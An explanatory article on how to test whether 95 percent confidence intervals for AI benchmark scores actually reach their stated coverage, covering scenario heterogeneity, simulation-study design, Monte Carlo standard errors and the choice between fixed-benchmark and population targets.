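# Testing benchmark confidence intervals by their coverage when scenarios differ

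## What a 95 percent interval promises about a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for marking them. Developers run a model on the tasks and publish the share it completes as its score. The score is an estimate, because a second run or another set of similar tasks would give a slightly different number. Careful evaluators therefore report a confidence interval around it, usually a 95 percent interval. The 95 percent is a testable claim about the method used to compute the interval. If the benchmark were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals should contain the true score. The share that actually do is called the method's coverage. Some common methods have coverage well below 95 percent, often because the tasks differ from each other in ways the method doesn't account for.

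### Scenarios, configurations and rollouts

Benchmarks for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software) have more structure than a list of exam questions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DigiWorld, which consists of 15 purpose-built Android apps. The agent looks at screenshots and taps, types or scrolls. Each app has several scenarios, which are task templates such as "send some amount of money to some recipient". A configuration turns the template into one concrete task by fixing the amount and recipient, the contents of the app's database, the visual theme and the starting screen. A rollout is a single attempt at a configuration. Two rollouts of the same configuration can end differently because the agent samples its actions at random. After each rollout, the benchmark software checks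 the app's state and records a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail.

DigiWorld has 387 scenarios and more than 3.2 million configurations. At 20 rollouts per scenario, a model makes 7,740 attempts. Even if every attempt used a new configuration, the run would cover about 0.24 percent of them, so any claim about the model's performance across all configurations is an inference from that sample.

A small probability model is enough to reason about this layout. Write $Y_{gscr}$ for the outcome of rollout $r$ on configuration $c$ of scenario $s$ in group $g$, where a group is an app or some other family of scenarios. Then

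$$Y_{gscr} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_{gsc}), \qquad p_{gsc} = \mu_g + u_{gs} + v_{gsc}.$$

A Bernoulli draw is a coin flip with a given chance of coming up 1. That chance has three parts here. The group mean $\mu_g$ is the average success rate in the group, the scenario offset $u_{gs}$ is how much easier or harder this scenario is than the group's average, and the configuration offset $v_{gsc}$ does the same for one configuration within its scenario. Both offsets average zero. D'Oro and colleagues estimate that in DigiWorld the scenario offsets have a standard deviation of about 0.25 and the configuration offsets one of about 0.05. So in an app with a group mean of 0.40, an easy scenario with an offset of +0.25, met in a slightly awkward configuration with an offset of −0.05, gives the agent a 60 percent chance on every rollout. (Offsets this large can push the sum below 0 or above 1. A simulation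 then has to clip it, which shifts the group's real average a little away from $\mu_g$.)

### From a score to an interval

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation that the score would show over many repetitions of the whole benchmark. Nobody has many repetitions, so an analyst estimates the standard error from the spread inside the one run at hand. For $N$ independent pass-or-fail outcomes with an observed pass rate $\hat{p}$, the textbook version, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set out in order to criticise it, is

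$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N}}, \qquad \text{interval} = \hat{p} \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which has 95 percent of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The central limit theorem (the CLT of the title) justifies using that curve when $N$ is large. If an agent passes 41 of 100 rollouts, the estimate is 0.41, the standard error is about 0.049, and the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.51.

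If those 100 rollouts were 20 scenarios with five attempts each, this is a naive interval, because the formula ignores that each group of five outcomes shares a scenario. The meaning of an interval also depends on whether a repetition would use new tasks or the same ones. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with about 100 tasks and five runs on each, reports two intervals for the same score. The headline interval reflects how far the score would move on a different but equally reasonable set of tasks, and the other reflects the agent's own randomness on the existing tasks. Each interval is meant to contain a different true value, which is usually called the estimand and written $\theta$.

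### Ninety-five percent of what

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, restate the definition from Jerzy Neyman's 1930s theory. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals, in repeated sampling, have a 95 percent probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. Because this probability belongs to the procedure, it doesn't carry over to the interval from 0.31 to 0.51 once the data are in. That interval either contains $\theta$ or it doesn't, so the probability that it does is either 1 or 0.

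Morey and colleagues use a deliberately extreme example to show why a procedure's coverage should not be read as the probability that a particular interval contains the truth. Their procedure takes two independent measurements of a quantity. If the first is larger than the second, it reports the interval from minus infinity to infinity; otherwise it reports an empty interval. Before the measurements, the chance of getting an interval that contains the truth is exactly one half, so this is a valid 50 percent procedure. Afterwards, the reported interval is known to be either right or wrong, and "50 percent" describes neither case. Real methods are less extreme, but their coverage is still a long-run property of the procedure, and measuring it takes many uses of the procedure.

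Most people who use 95 percent intervals misinterpret them. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one survey, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95 percent interval. Only about 2 percent rejected all six, and experience made little difference to how well people did. The questionnaire has been criticized, but later surveys in Spain and China found similar misunderstandings.

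In simulation, a repeat of a benchmark gives a score inside the original 95 percent interval only about 83 percent of the time, so about one rerun in six should fall outside it. Expecting 95 percent of future results to fall inside is a misreading that the review describes, and it is easy to make with benchmarks. The new score has its own error, so the gap between two equally precise scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ standard errors. The interval's half-width of 1.96 standard errors is therefore only about 1.39 standard deviations of the gap.

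The stated 95 percent is the interval's nominal coverage. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, this rate holds "if all the assumptions used to compute the intervals were correct". Actual coverage is how often the method's intervals contain the true value under a stated probability model for the data, whether or not that model fits the method's assumptions. The two can differ even when the data have no scenario structure. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 independent questions, textbook intervals with nominal 95 percent coverage contained the true value 92.5 percent of the time.

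When actual coverage is below nominal, the method under-covers, typically because its intervals are too narrow or centre on the wrong value. Over-coverage is the reverse, and usually means the intervals are too wide. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the definition of valid coverage. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, trace two standards to Neyman, coverage of exactly 95 percent and the less known standard of at least 95 percent. Under the looser standard, a method that covers 99 percent of the time is valid, though its intervals are probably wider than necessary.

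### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

Analysts can also compute intervals without a standard error, using bootstrap or Bayesian methods. For a bootstrap interval, the analyst draws a new data set from the observed one, with replacement, and recomputes the score. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst takes the middle 95 percent of the recomputed scores. Whether the analyst resamples rollouts or whole scenarios matters a great deal. A Bayesian credible interval starts from a prior distribution, which states how plausible each value of $\theta$ was before the run. The analyst updates the prior with the data and chooses an interval that contains 95 percent of the updated probability. A credible interval does let the analyst say that $\theta$ lies inside it with 95 percent probability, given the prior and the model.

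Neyman wrote his standard for confidence intervals, but it can also be applied to credible intervals, because any method that turns data into a lower and an upper limit can be judged by counting hits and misses. Bowyer and colleagues judge all their methods this way, while acknowledging that the two kinds of interval differ in meaning. There is also a Bayesian argument for doing so. Little (2011), in *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular*, argues that Bayesian inference is clearly best when the model is given, but that this is never the case. Checking that 95 percent credible intervals cover the unknown value in 95 percent of repeated samples offers some protection against a bad model, which a strict Bayesian analysis does not have built in.

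A coverage check is less informative when the simulation draws each true value from the same prior that the Bayesian method uses, because the method's average coverage is then 95 percent by the rules of probability. The basic experiment in Bowyer and colleagues does this, drawing true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 for a Bayesian method that assumes a uniform prior. The setup therefore partly guarantees the good average coverage, though they also ran versions with other priors. Neyman's definition is stricter because it requires 95 percent coverage at every true value separately.

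*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) shows how to test whether intervals miss more often for some true values than for others. Its first experiment generated 1,000 synthetic data sets with varying true values, and about 5 percent of the intervals missed. A method that nearly always failed for a few true values could have the same overall miss rate. So a follow-up experiment took 20 of the true values that the intervals had missed and generated 1,000 new data sets for each. The intervals missed between 37 and 54 times per thousand for each of the 20 values, and 4.49 percent of the time overall. The original misses were due to chance variation in the data, with no sign that the method performed worse for those values.

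### Two meanings of heterogeneous noise

When D'Oro and colleagues describe a simulated condition as having "heterogeneous" noise within apps, they mean that the true success rates differ across scenarios, that is, the offsets $u_{gs}$ and $v_{gsc}$ are not all zero. A statistician unfamiliar with the paper might well take the phrase to mean heteroscedastic noise, where the random error around the true rate has a larger variance in some scenarios than in others.

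Meta-analysis, the pooling of results from several studies, has separate symbols for variation in true effects and variation within studies. *Fixed-effects model* (2020) writes $\tau^2$ for the between-study variance, the spread of the true effects, and $\sigma_i^2$ for the within-study variance of study $i$, which may be different for every study. Leaving out a nonzero $\tau^2$ tends to give standard errors that are too small and intervals with too little coverage. *A bivariate likelihood approach for estimation of a pooled continuous effect size* (2021) simulates settings where only the true effects differ, settings where the within-study variances differ too, and settings where neither differs.

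For pass-or-fail outcomes, differences in true rate and differences in noise are linked, because a Bernoulli draw with success probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Scenarios with success rates of 0.5 and 0.9, for example, have variances of 0.25 and 0.09. Still, either difference can occur without the other. In scenarios with rates of 0.2 and 0.8, a single outcome has the same variance, 0.16. And if two scenarios both have a true rate of 0.5, but one has 5 rollouts and the other has 50, the observed pass rate of the first has ten times the variance of the second.

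If we randomly pick one of the two scenarios, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, and attempt it once, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.5, so its variance is 0.25. Of this, 0.09 comes from the difference between the scenarios and 0.16 from chance within a scenario. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same split for language-model benchmarks and calls the parts data variance and prediction variance. Averaging more rollouts on the same two scenarios shrinks only the 0.16, while averaging over more scenarios shrinks both parts.

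Heteroscedastic noise can also prevent exact coverage, even in very simple problems. Little mentions the Behrens–Fisher problem, which is to compare two normal means when the variances are unknown and unequal. No procedure for it has exactly the nominal coverage at all values of the unknowns, so some gap between nominal and actual coverage is unavoidable, and we still have to find out how large it is.

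### Forecasts can wait for the answer

Weather services and epidemiologists also publish 95 percent intervals, but they can check theirs without simulation because they are prediction intervals. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) defines a prediction interval as one for a future value, which is still random at the time of the forecast, whereas a confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown parameter. Some textbooks confusingly use "confidence interval" for both.

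A forecast's interval can be checked directly once the value it predicts is known. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combine influenza forecasts from around 30 teams into weekly predictions of hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compares the national predictions with the admissions that hospitals later reported. The operational forecast's 95 percent intervals contained the reported figure 80.8 percent of the time in the 2022–23 season, 90.7 percent in 2023–24 and 91.7 percent in 2024–25. These measurements are rough because each season has only a few dozen forecasts and neighbouring weeks resemble each other.

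A benchmark's true score $\theta$ is the expected success rate over all scenarios of a certain kind, including those nobody has written, so no amount of real data can determine it exactly. Rerunning the benchmark gives another estimate with its own error, and a much larger rerun gives a more precise estimate for the scenarios it includes. Testing a confidence interval therefore requires an artificial benchmark. As Morris and colleagues explain, the strength of a simulation study is that some truth is known from the process that generates the data. Whoever writes the simulation chooses the group means and the spread of the offsets, and can work out $\theta$ before computing any intervals.

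## How coverage is estimated from repeated simulated benchmarks

In a coverage study, a researcher generates hundreds or thousands of complete benchmarks from one probability model, computes one interval per method from each benchmark, and counts how many of each method's intervals contain the true score.

### The loop, step by step

```
choose the data-generating mechanism and its parameters
theta = true score under that mechanism
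set the random seed once

for i = 1 to n:                        # n repetitions
    data = one complete simulated benchmark
    for each method m:
        low, high = interval of m, computed from data
        hit[m, i]   = 1 if low <= theta <= high, else 0
        width[m, i] = high - low

for each method m:
    coverage[m]   = average of hit[m, :]
    mean_width[m] = average of width[m, :]
```

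The second line can go wrong if the group mean is used as the true score, because clipping success rates to between 0 and 1 can change their average. For example, an app might have a group mean of 0.40 and normally distributed scenario and configuration offsets, with the standard deviations estimated for DigiWorld, 0.25 and 0.05. More success rates then fall below 0 than above 1, so clipping raises the average, and the true score is about 0.406. On a large benchmark where the score has a standard error of 0.01, a perfect 95 percent method would appear to cover only about 91 percent of the time if it were tested against 0.40.

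When the true score has no convenient formula, Morris and colleagues suggest estimating it from a simulated data set so large that the estimate's error is negligible. Averaging ten million simulated success rates would give the 0.406 with a standard error below 0.0001. This preliminary run needs random numbers separate from those of the main loop.

Suppose the first repetition gives the result from the earlier example, 41 passes in 100 rollouts. The naive interval, 0.31 to 0.51, contains the true score of 0.406, so the program records a hit and a width of 0.19. If the agent passes 55 rollouts in the next repetition, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.65, and the program records a miss. The methods must compute their intervals from the passes and fails alone. The program that generates the data also has the true score and the spread of the offsets, but a real evaluator wouldn't have either.

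All methods should be tested on the same simulated data. An unlucky draw of scenarios then affects every method, and much of its effect cancels when we compare them. Suppose method A's interval covers the true value in 93 percent of repetitions, method B's covers it in 95 percent, and B's interval always contains A's. Then B covers the true value when A does not in only 2 percent of repetitions. With 1,000 shared repetitions, the estimated difference of 2 points has a standard error of about 0.4 points. If each method had its own 1,000 data sets, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, too large to detect a 2-point difference reliably.

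The seed is the starting point of the random-number generator. Morris and colleagues advise setting it once and saving the generator's state at the start of each repetition, so that a programmer can rerun any repetition that fails. They also warn about packages that reset the seed internally. If a bootstrap routine did this inside the loop, it could return the generator to the same point every time. The program would then produce the same benchmark repeatedly, and 2,000 repetitions might contain no more information than one or two.

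Some methods occasionally return no interval, for example because a fitting algorithm doesn't converge. If the failures happen on the hardest data sets, and the researcher drops those data sets for the failing method only, that method's coverage will look better than it should. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting how often each method failed and under which conditions.

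Saving the point estimates and standard errors is also useful, because the effects of bias and incorrect standard errors can cancel in the coverage figure. Morris and colleagues give an example from survival analysis, in which a misspecified model produced estimates about 10 percent too close to zero. Its 95 percent intervals still covered the true value 96.0 percent of the time, because the model also overstated its standard errors by 11.5 percent. To separate the two faults, they count how often the intervals contain the method's average estimate instead of the true value. This "bias-eliminated coverage" was 97.2 percent, so the intervals were too wide for how much the estimates varied.

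### How precise the estimate is

A coverage estimate comes from a finite number of repetitions, so it has a standard error too. Let $c$ be a method's actual coverage. In each repetition, the hit indicator is a Bernoulli draw with probability $c$ and variance $c(1-c)$. The repetitions are independent, so the average of $n$ indicators has variance $c(1-c)/n$. The square root is the Monte Carlo standard error:

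$$\text{MCSE}(\hat{c}) = \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

In practice, the estimate $\hat{c}$ replaces $c$. This gives the textbook formula behind the naive interval, with repetitions in place of rollouts. The repetitions are independent, as the formula assumes, provided the random numbers are generated correctly.

| Repetitions | MCSE at 95% coverage (points) | Where 95% of estimates fall if coverage is exactly 95% | MCSE at 50% coverage (points) |
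|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | 92.0% to 98.0% | 3.5 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 93.1% to 96.9% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 93.6% to 96.4% | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 94.0% to 96.0% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 94.6% to 95.4% | 0.5 |

D'Oro and colleagues use 200 repetitions for DigiWorld. That is plenty to show that a method's 95 percent intervals cover only 60 percent of the time, but too few to reliably detect small shortfalls. A method with an actual coverage of 92.5 percent, like the textbook intervals at 100 questions, would still have an estimated coverage of 95 percent or more in about one in nine studies of 200 repetitions. With 2,000 repetitions, this would almost never happen.

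The formula gives a standard error of zero when all 200 out of 200 intervals contain the true value. This can't be right, because a method with 98.5 percent coverage would produce the same result about 5 percent of the time.

To choose the number of repetitions in advance, we can solve the formula for $n$. For a standard error of 0.5 points at 95 percent coverage,

$$n = \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{0.005^2} = 1{,}900.$$

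Halving the standard error of a coverage estimate takes four times as many repetitions. The worst case is a true coverage of 50 percent, where a standard error of 0.5 percentage points takes 10,000 repetitions. Planning for that case is probably unnecessary here, because precision matters more near 95 percent. A method meant to cover 95 percent of the time has failed whether its true coverage is 48 or 52 percent.

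*Comparing variable and feature selection strategies for prediction* (Hoessly, Frossard and colleagues, 2025), a published plan for a medical simulation study, uses this calculation to justify 1,500 repetitions, which give a standard error of about 0.6 points at 95 percent coverage and 1.3 points at 50 percent. However, its summary of performance measures lists prediction accuracy and calibration, not coverage, and the formula does not give the precision of those measures. Each measure has its own Monte Carlo standard error. For the mean width of an interval, Siepe and colleagues give the standard deviation of the widths divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which is often very small. If the widths had a standard deviation of 0.02, then 200 repetitions would give the mean width a standard error of about 0.0014, while coverage estimated from the same run would have a standard error of 1.5 points.

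### More bootstrap replicates don't replace repetitions

A coverage study of a bootstrap method has two loops, whose sizes are easy to confuse. The outer loop generates $n$ benchmarks, and the inner loop resamples each benchmark $B$ times to build one interval. A larger $B$ reduces the random variation that resampling adds to the interval's endpoints. But each interval still counts as a single hit or miss, so the coverage estimate is an average of $n$ zeros and ones, and $B$ doesn't appear in the formula for its standard error.

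A budget of two million resamples allows 200 repetitions with 10,000 replicates each, or 2,000 repetitions with 1,000 replicates each. At 95 percent coverage, the Monte Carlo standard error is 1.5 percentage points under the first plan and 0.5 under the second. However, the number of replicates, $B$, should not be too small, because with very few replicates the interval's endpoints become erratic and the study effectively tests a different, worse method. A sensible choice is the number of replicates that evaluators would use on a real benchmark.

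Adding replicates does not fix the method either. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 per interval, and their bootstrap intervals still contained the true value too rarely on small data sets. Resampling can only reuse the outcomes in the sample. If a model answers all ten questions on a benchmark correctly, every replicate has a score of 100 percent, however many are drawn.

### Fixed parameters or a prior

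The most direct way to know the true value is to fix the model's parameters. The group means and the spread of the offsets stay the same in every repetition, while the individual scenarios and rollouts vary. This gives the method's coverage at that one setting. Finding its coverage at other settings requires a new set of repetitions with different parameters.

Meta-analysts do this routinely for a similar problem, with trials in place of scenarios. In *A comparison of the statistical performance of different meta-analysis models*, da Costa and Sutton (2019) tested how well seven models estimate the way a painkiller's effect changes with age. They fixed the true average change and drew each trial's own value around it. They ran every combination of eight numbers of trials, two true averages and four levels of variation between trials, for a total of 64 conditions. This design can reveal interactions,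 such as a method that fails only when there are few trials and they differ a lot. It also produces false alarms, because if a method with perfect coverage were tested in 64 independent conditions, about three of its coverage estimates would fall outside the 95 percent range in the table by chance.

Alternatively, the author can draw the parameters themselves from a prior distribution. The basic experiment in Bowyer and colleagues draws 100 true accuracies and generates 200 data sets for each, at each of four benchmark sizes, which makes 80,000 data sets. The headline result is then an average coverage,

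$$\bar{c} = \int c(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $c(\theta)$ is the coverage at one true value and $\pi$ is the prior. This is a reasonable summary for someone who expects to meet benchmarks like those in the prior, but it falls short of Neyman's standard. Morris and colleagues also want methods judged at each true value, and recommend against averaging over them.

They don't extend this to every way of splitting the results. In one of their examples, a correct method had 95.0 percent coverage over 30,000 repetitions, but 91.5 percent in the third of repetitions with the smallest estimated standard errors and 98.0 percent in the third with the largest. This is not a concern, because an estimated standard error depends partly on chance, and an analyst with one data set can't tell which third it belongs to.

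Drawing from a prior also changes the Monte Carlo standard error. With $M$ true values and $R$ data sets for each, the variance of the estimated average coverage is

$$\frac{\text{Var}[c(\theta)]}{M} + \frac{\text{E}[c(\theta)(1-c(\theta))]}{MR}.$$

The 200 data sets that share a true value also share its coverage, so they don't provide 200 independent estimates of average coverage. Suppose coverage averages 95 percent and varies between true values with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 true values and 200 data sets each, the standard error of the average is about 0.5 points. Treating all 20,000 hit-or-miss results as independent would give 0.15 points, the same mistake the naive interval makes with benchmark results. Bowyer and colleagues avoid the problem by repeating the whole experiment five times with new true values, and they report standard errors of around 0.1 points or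 less.

### Drawing from a pool of real runs

Both approaches depend on a probability model that may not resemble real results. A third approach is to take a large collection of real runs, treat its overall score as the truth, and check how often intervals computed from small subsets contain that score.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimated coverage by repeated sampling for agents that learn to play Atari games by trial and error. At the time, researchers typically trained such an agent three to ten times and reported an average or median score. Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm 200 times on each of 26 games and took the score over all 200 runs as the true value. They then drew 10,000 sets of $K$ runs without replacement, computed 95 percent bootstrap intervals from each set, and counted how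 often the intervals contained the true value. With three runs, the intervals contained it too rarely. With about ten, the simplest kind of bootstrap interval did well.

Drawing without replacement from a finite pool makes coverage look better than it is. A set of $K$ runs is part of the pool that defines the truth, so its average tends to be closer to the pool's average than to the algorithm's real long-run average. For a mean score and a pool of $N$ runs, the variance of the gap is

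$$\frac{S^2}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right),$$

where $S^2$ is the variance between runs in the pool. An ordinary interval doesn't include the factor in brackets, so it is slightly too wide for this test. With 200 runs in the pool, an interval that would cover exactly 95 percent of the time with unlimited runs appears to cover 95.2 percent at $K = 3$, 95.6 percent at $K = 10$, 97.6 percent at $K = 50$ and 99.4 percent at $K = 100$. At $K = 200$ it can't miss. The effect is therefore too small to matter much for the main findings of Agarwal and colleagues, and it works against the under-coverage that they found at three runs.

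Drawing with replacement removes the factor, because each draw then comes from the full pool. The true value used to check coverage is still the pool's average, however. Morris and colleagues note that such results apply to an infinite population with exactly the characteristics of the data set. A pool of 200 runs estimates the algorithm's real average with an error about 22 percent as large as that of a ten-run average. Drawing 10,000 or a million subsets doesn't reduce this error, and the Monte Carlo standard error doesn't include it, since that measures only the variation from choosing subsets.

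A simulation can also use real data. Hoessly and colleagues plan to draw real patient records from a Swiss transplant registry and simulate the medical outcomes from a fitted model, so the true probabilities are known and the mix of patients stays realistic. A benchmark author could similarly take the pass rates observed in real scenarios as the true rates and simulate new rollouts. But observed rates vary more than true rates, because they also include chance variation from the rollouts. If the true rates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the rates observed over five rollouts have a standard deviation of about 0.32. Simulating from the observed rates would therefore exaggerate the differences between scenarios.

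### Planning and reporting a coverage study

Morris and colleagues organise the planning of a simulation study under five headings, with the acronym ADEMP. A plan for a small study of benchmark intervals might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Aims | Find out whether two interval methods reach 95 percent coverage when scenarios differ |
| Data-generating mechanisms | 20, 50 or 100 scenarios; scenario offsets with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1 or 0.25; five rollouts each; all nine combinations |
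| Estimands | Expected success rate over all scenarios that the mechanism can generate |
| Methods | The naive interval and a bootstrap that resamples whole scenarios |
| Performance measures | Coverage and mean width, each with its Monte Carlo standard error |

The estimand is specified before the methods because two methods can estimate different true values. Testing both against one of those values would make the method that estimates the other look wrong only because its target is different.

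Statisticians often omit these details in their own work. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine* and found that 93 didn't mention Monte Carlo standard errors. Of the 87 that the review counts as reporting a number of repetitions, only four justified it. One of those four chose 10,000 mainly to keep computing time reasonable, and a reviewer supplied the argument about precision. The most common choices were 500 and 1,000. Of the 79 studies where coverage was relevant, 42 reported it, but only 11 of 80 reported interval length. Without the length, a reader can't tell whether a method reached 95 percent coverage efficiently or by producing very wide intervals.

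Siepe and colleagues found similar results in 100 psychology articles from 2021 and 2022. The median number of repetitions was 900, 8 percent of the studies justified the number they used, and 77 percent gave no measure of uncertainty for their results. The drop from 93 to 77 percent is weak evidence of progress, because the second review covered a different field and counted even box plots as a measure of uncertainty.

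Running more repetitions per condition is not always the best use of a budget, because it leaves fewer conditions to study. With 20,000 repetitions, a researcher can study ten conditions at 2,000 each or 100 conditions at 200 each. The first plan can detect a coverage shortfall of two percentage points, but the second is more likely to include a condition where the method fails badly. Siepe and colleagues suggest first deciding what difference in coverage would matter, and choosing enough repetitions to detect it.

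Siepe and colleagues also offer a template, ADEMP-PreReg, which turns the five headings into a list of questions with example answers. Researchers can fill it in and post it publicly before running the study. This makes it harder to try many data-generating mechanisms and report only those that favour a new method, or to decide after seeing a coverage of 93 percent that 93 is acceptable. Researchers can still change the plan if they disclose the change. In their worked example, Siepe and colleagues raised the number of repetitions after registration because the original number didn't guarantee enough precision in the worst case.

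Preregistration offers weaker protection here than in a clinical trial. Simulated data take so little effort to generate that a researcher can run the whole study, pick the favourable conditions and register the plan afterwards, and others can't easily tell. Shared code is easier to check because anyone can rerun the loop with another seed or a less convenient mechanism. Siepe and colleagues found no available code for 64 percent of the studies they reviewed.

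## Which true value the interval must contain

A model's true score on a benchmark can mean its expected score on exactly the scenarios in the benchmark, or its expected score on the population of scenarios they came from. The same interval can pass a coverage test against one of these values and fail it against the other.

Write $p_s$ for the model's success rate in scenario $s$, averaged over its configurations. For a benchmark with $S$ scenarios, the two targets are

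$$\theta_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s, \qquad \theta_{\text{pop}} = \text{E}[p_s],$$

where the expectation runs over every scenario that the data-generating mechanism can produce. The two targets imply different repetitions. To repeat a benchmark for the fixed target, we keep the scenarios and collect new rollouts. For the population target, we draw new scenarios as well. In the simulation program, the line that draws the scenarios goes before the loop in the first case and inside it in the second.

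### One interval, two coverage rates

Suppose an agent attempts each of a benchmark's 100 scenarios once, with a success rate of 0.9 in 50 of them and 0.1 in the other 50. Its expected score is 0.5, so the naive formula uses a variance of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per outcome. But if the scenarios are fixed, only the rollouts are random, and each outcome has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The score's real standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/100} = 0.03$, while the formula gives 0.05. The 95 percent interval is therefore 1.67 times as wide as it should be. It extends 3.27 real standard errors to each side and covers the true value about 99.9 percent of the time.

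If every repetition instead draws 100 new scenarios from a large pool that is half easy and half hard, the number of easy scenarios varies between repetitions. This adds the missing 0.16 to the variance of each outcome. The true standard error is then 0.05, and intervals from the same formula have close to 95 percent coverage.

The gap between the two variances has a simple form, which Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, derives from the law of total variance. For one rollout per scenario and a mean success rate of $\bar{p}$,

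$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}(p_s-\bar{p})^2.$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the success rates across scenarios, 0.16 in the example. It can't be negative, so the naive variance is never too small for the fixed target, apart from estimation error. In Ye's extreme case, the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its score is the same in every rerun, but the formula still uses a variance of 0.25.

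An evaluator with one rollout per scenario couldn't correct this from the data. A benchmark with 100 scenarios that all have a success rate of 0.5 would produce the same mix of passes and fails, and in that case 0.25 would also be right for the fixed target. The evaluator needs at least two rollouts per scenario to tell these cases apart.

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the fixed target "benchmark accuracy" and the population target "generalized accuracy". In its example using GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, intervals based on the simple average of the question results were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

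### When one interval is wrong for both targets

With several rollouts per scenario, the naive interval can be too wide for one target and too narrow for the other. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For each of three models, they simulated 1,000 data sets of the same size, drawing success rates from a distribution matched to that model's results. They checked every interval against both targets.

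| Interval | Coverage of the population mean | Coverage of the mean for the 99 problems | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, all 495 runs pooled | 60–72% | 99.6–100% | 6.8–8.4 |
| Bootstrap that resamples whole problems | 93.5–94.8% | 100% | 12.4–18.3 |
| Designed for the fixed problems | 12–48% | 91–94.5% | 1.6–4.4 |

(The naive interval here is a Wilson interval, a variant of the textbook formula that behaves better near 0 and 100 percent.)

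The pooled interval doesn't have the right coverage for either target. The other two have roughly the right coverage for their own targets, but when each is tested against the other's target, one covers it too often and the other too rarely. The interval for the fixed problems did worst, at 91.3 percent, on data modelled on Qwen-Turbo, which tends to either always pass or always fail a given problem. Few problems then have mixed results, which probably makes the standard error hard to estimate.

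In the real results, the choice of target can change an interval's width by a factor of ten. Averaged over the 16 models, 79.7 percent of problems had five passes or five fails, so most of the variation was between problems. Qwen-Turbo scored 34.7 percent, and its 95 percent interval is 1.9 points wide if the target is the 99 problems and 19.0 points wide if the target is the population of problems.

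Zhou and colleagues drew new success rates for every data set and recomputed the mean for the 99 problems each time, so one simulation could test both targets. Drawing the scenarios only once and comparing the intervals with the population value gives the wrong coverage. Suppose a program draws 100 scenarios from the half-easy, half-hard pool and reuses them in every repetition, with five rollouts each. If 50 of them are easy, the naive interval will appear to cover the population value of 0.5 about 99.9 percent of the time. If 60 are easy, the expected score on those scenarios is 0.58, and coverage will appear to be below 1 percent. The correct figure, with new scenarios in every repetition, is about 70 percent.

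### MathArena's test with the questions held fixed

The MathArena platform tests language models on mathematics, from school competitions to questions taken from recent research papers. Its maintainers run each model four times per question and publish the textbook interval for all the pooled answers. Their paper *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a study of how often this interval covers the fixed target.

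The maintainers simulated 1,000 re-evaluations of each model on each benchmark, because rerunning the real models that many times would have cost too much. They used an item response model they had already fitted, which gives every language model an ability and every question a difficulty and a discrimination (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones). These values determine each model's probability of success on each question. The maintainers took the average of a model's fitted probabilities across a benchmark's questions as its true score on that benchmark. Every simulated re-evaluation used the same questions, with four answers per question.

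| Method | How it estimates the uncertainty | Coverage at nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled normal | Textbook formula on all answers | 95.99% |
| Wilson | Wilson formula on all answers | 98.83% |
| Question plug-in | Adds up $\hat{p}_j(1-\hat{p}_j)/4$ over the questions | 87.75% |
| Smoothed plug-in | The same, with $\hat{p}_j$ pulled towards one half | 98.54% |
| Question SD | Spread of the question averages | 96.80% |

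The plug-in method has the right idea for fixed questions, since it counts only the variation within each question. It fails because it estimates that variation from four answers. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly, the variance of one answer is 0.09. But the model gets all four answers right 66 percent of the time, and the method then assumes that this question has no variance. In general, with $R$ answers per question,

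$$\text{E}[\hat{p}_j(1-\hat{p}_j)] = \frac{R-1}{R}\,p_j(1-p_j).$$

With four answers, the estimated variance is on average a quarter too small and the standard error about 13 percent too small. That alone would reduce coverage to about 91 percent. The rest of the shortfall probably comes from small benchmarks, where the estimated standard error varies a lot between reruns.

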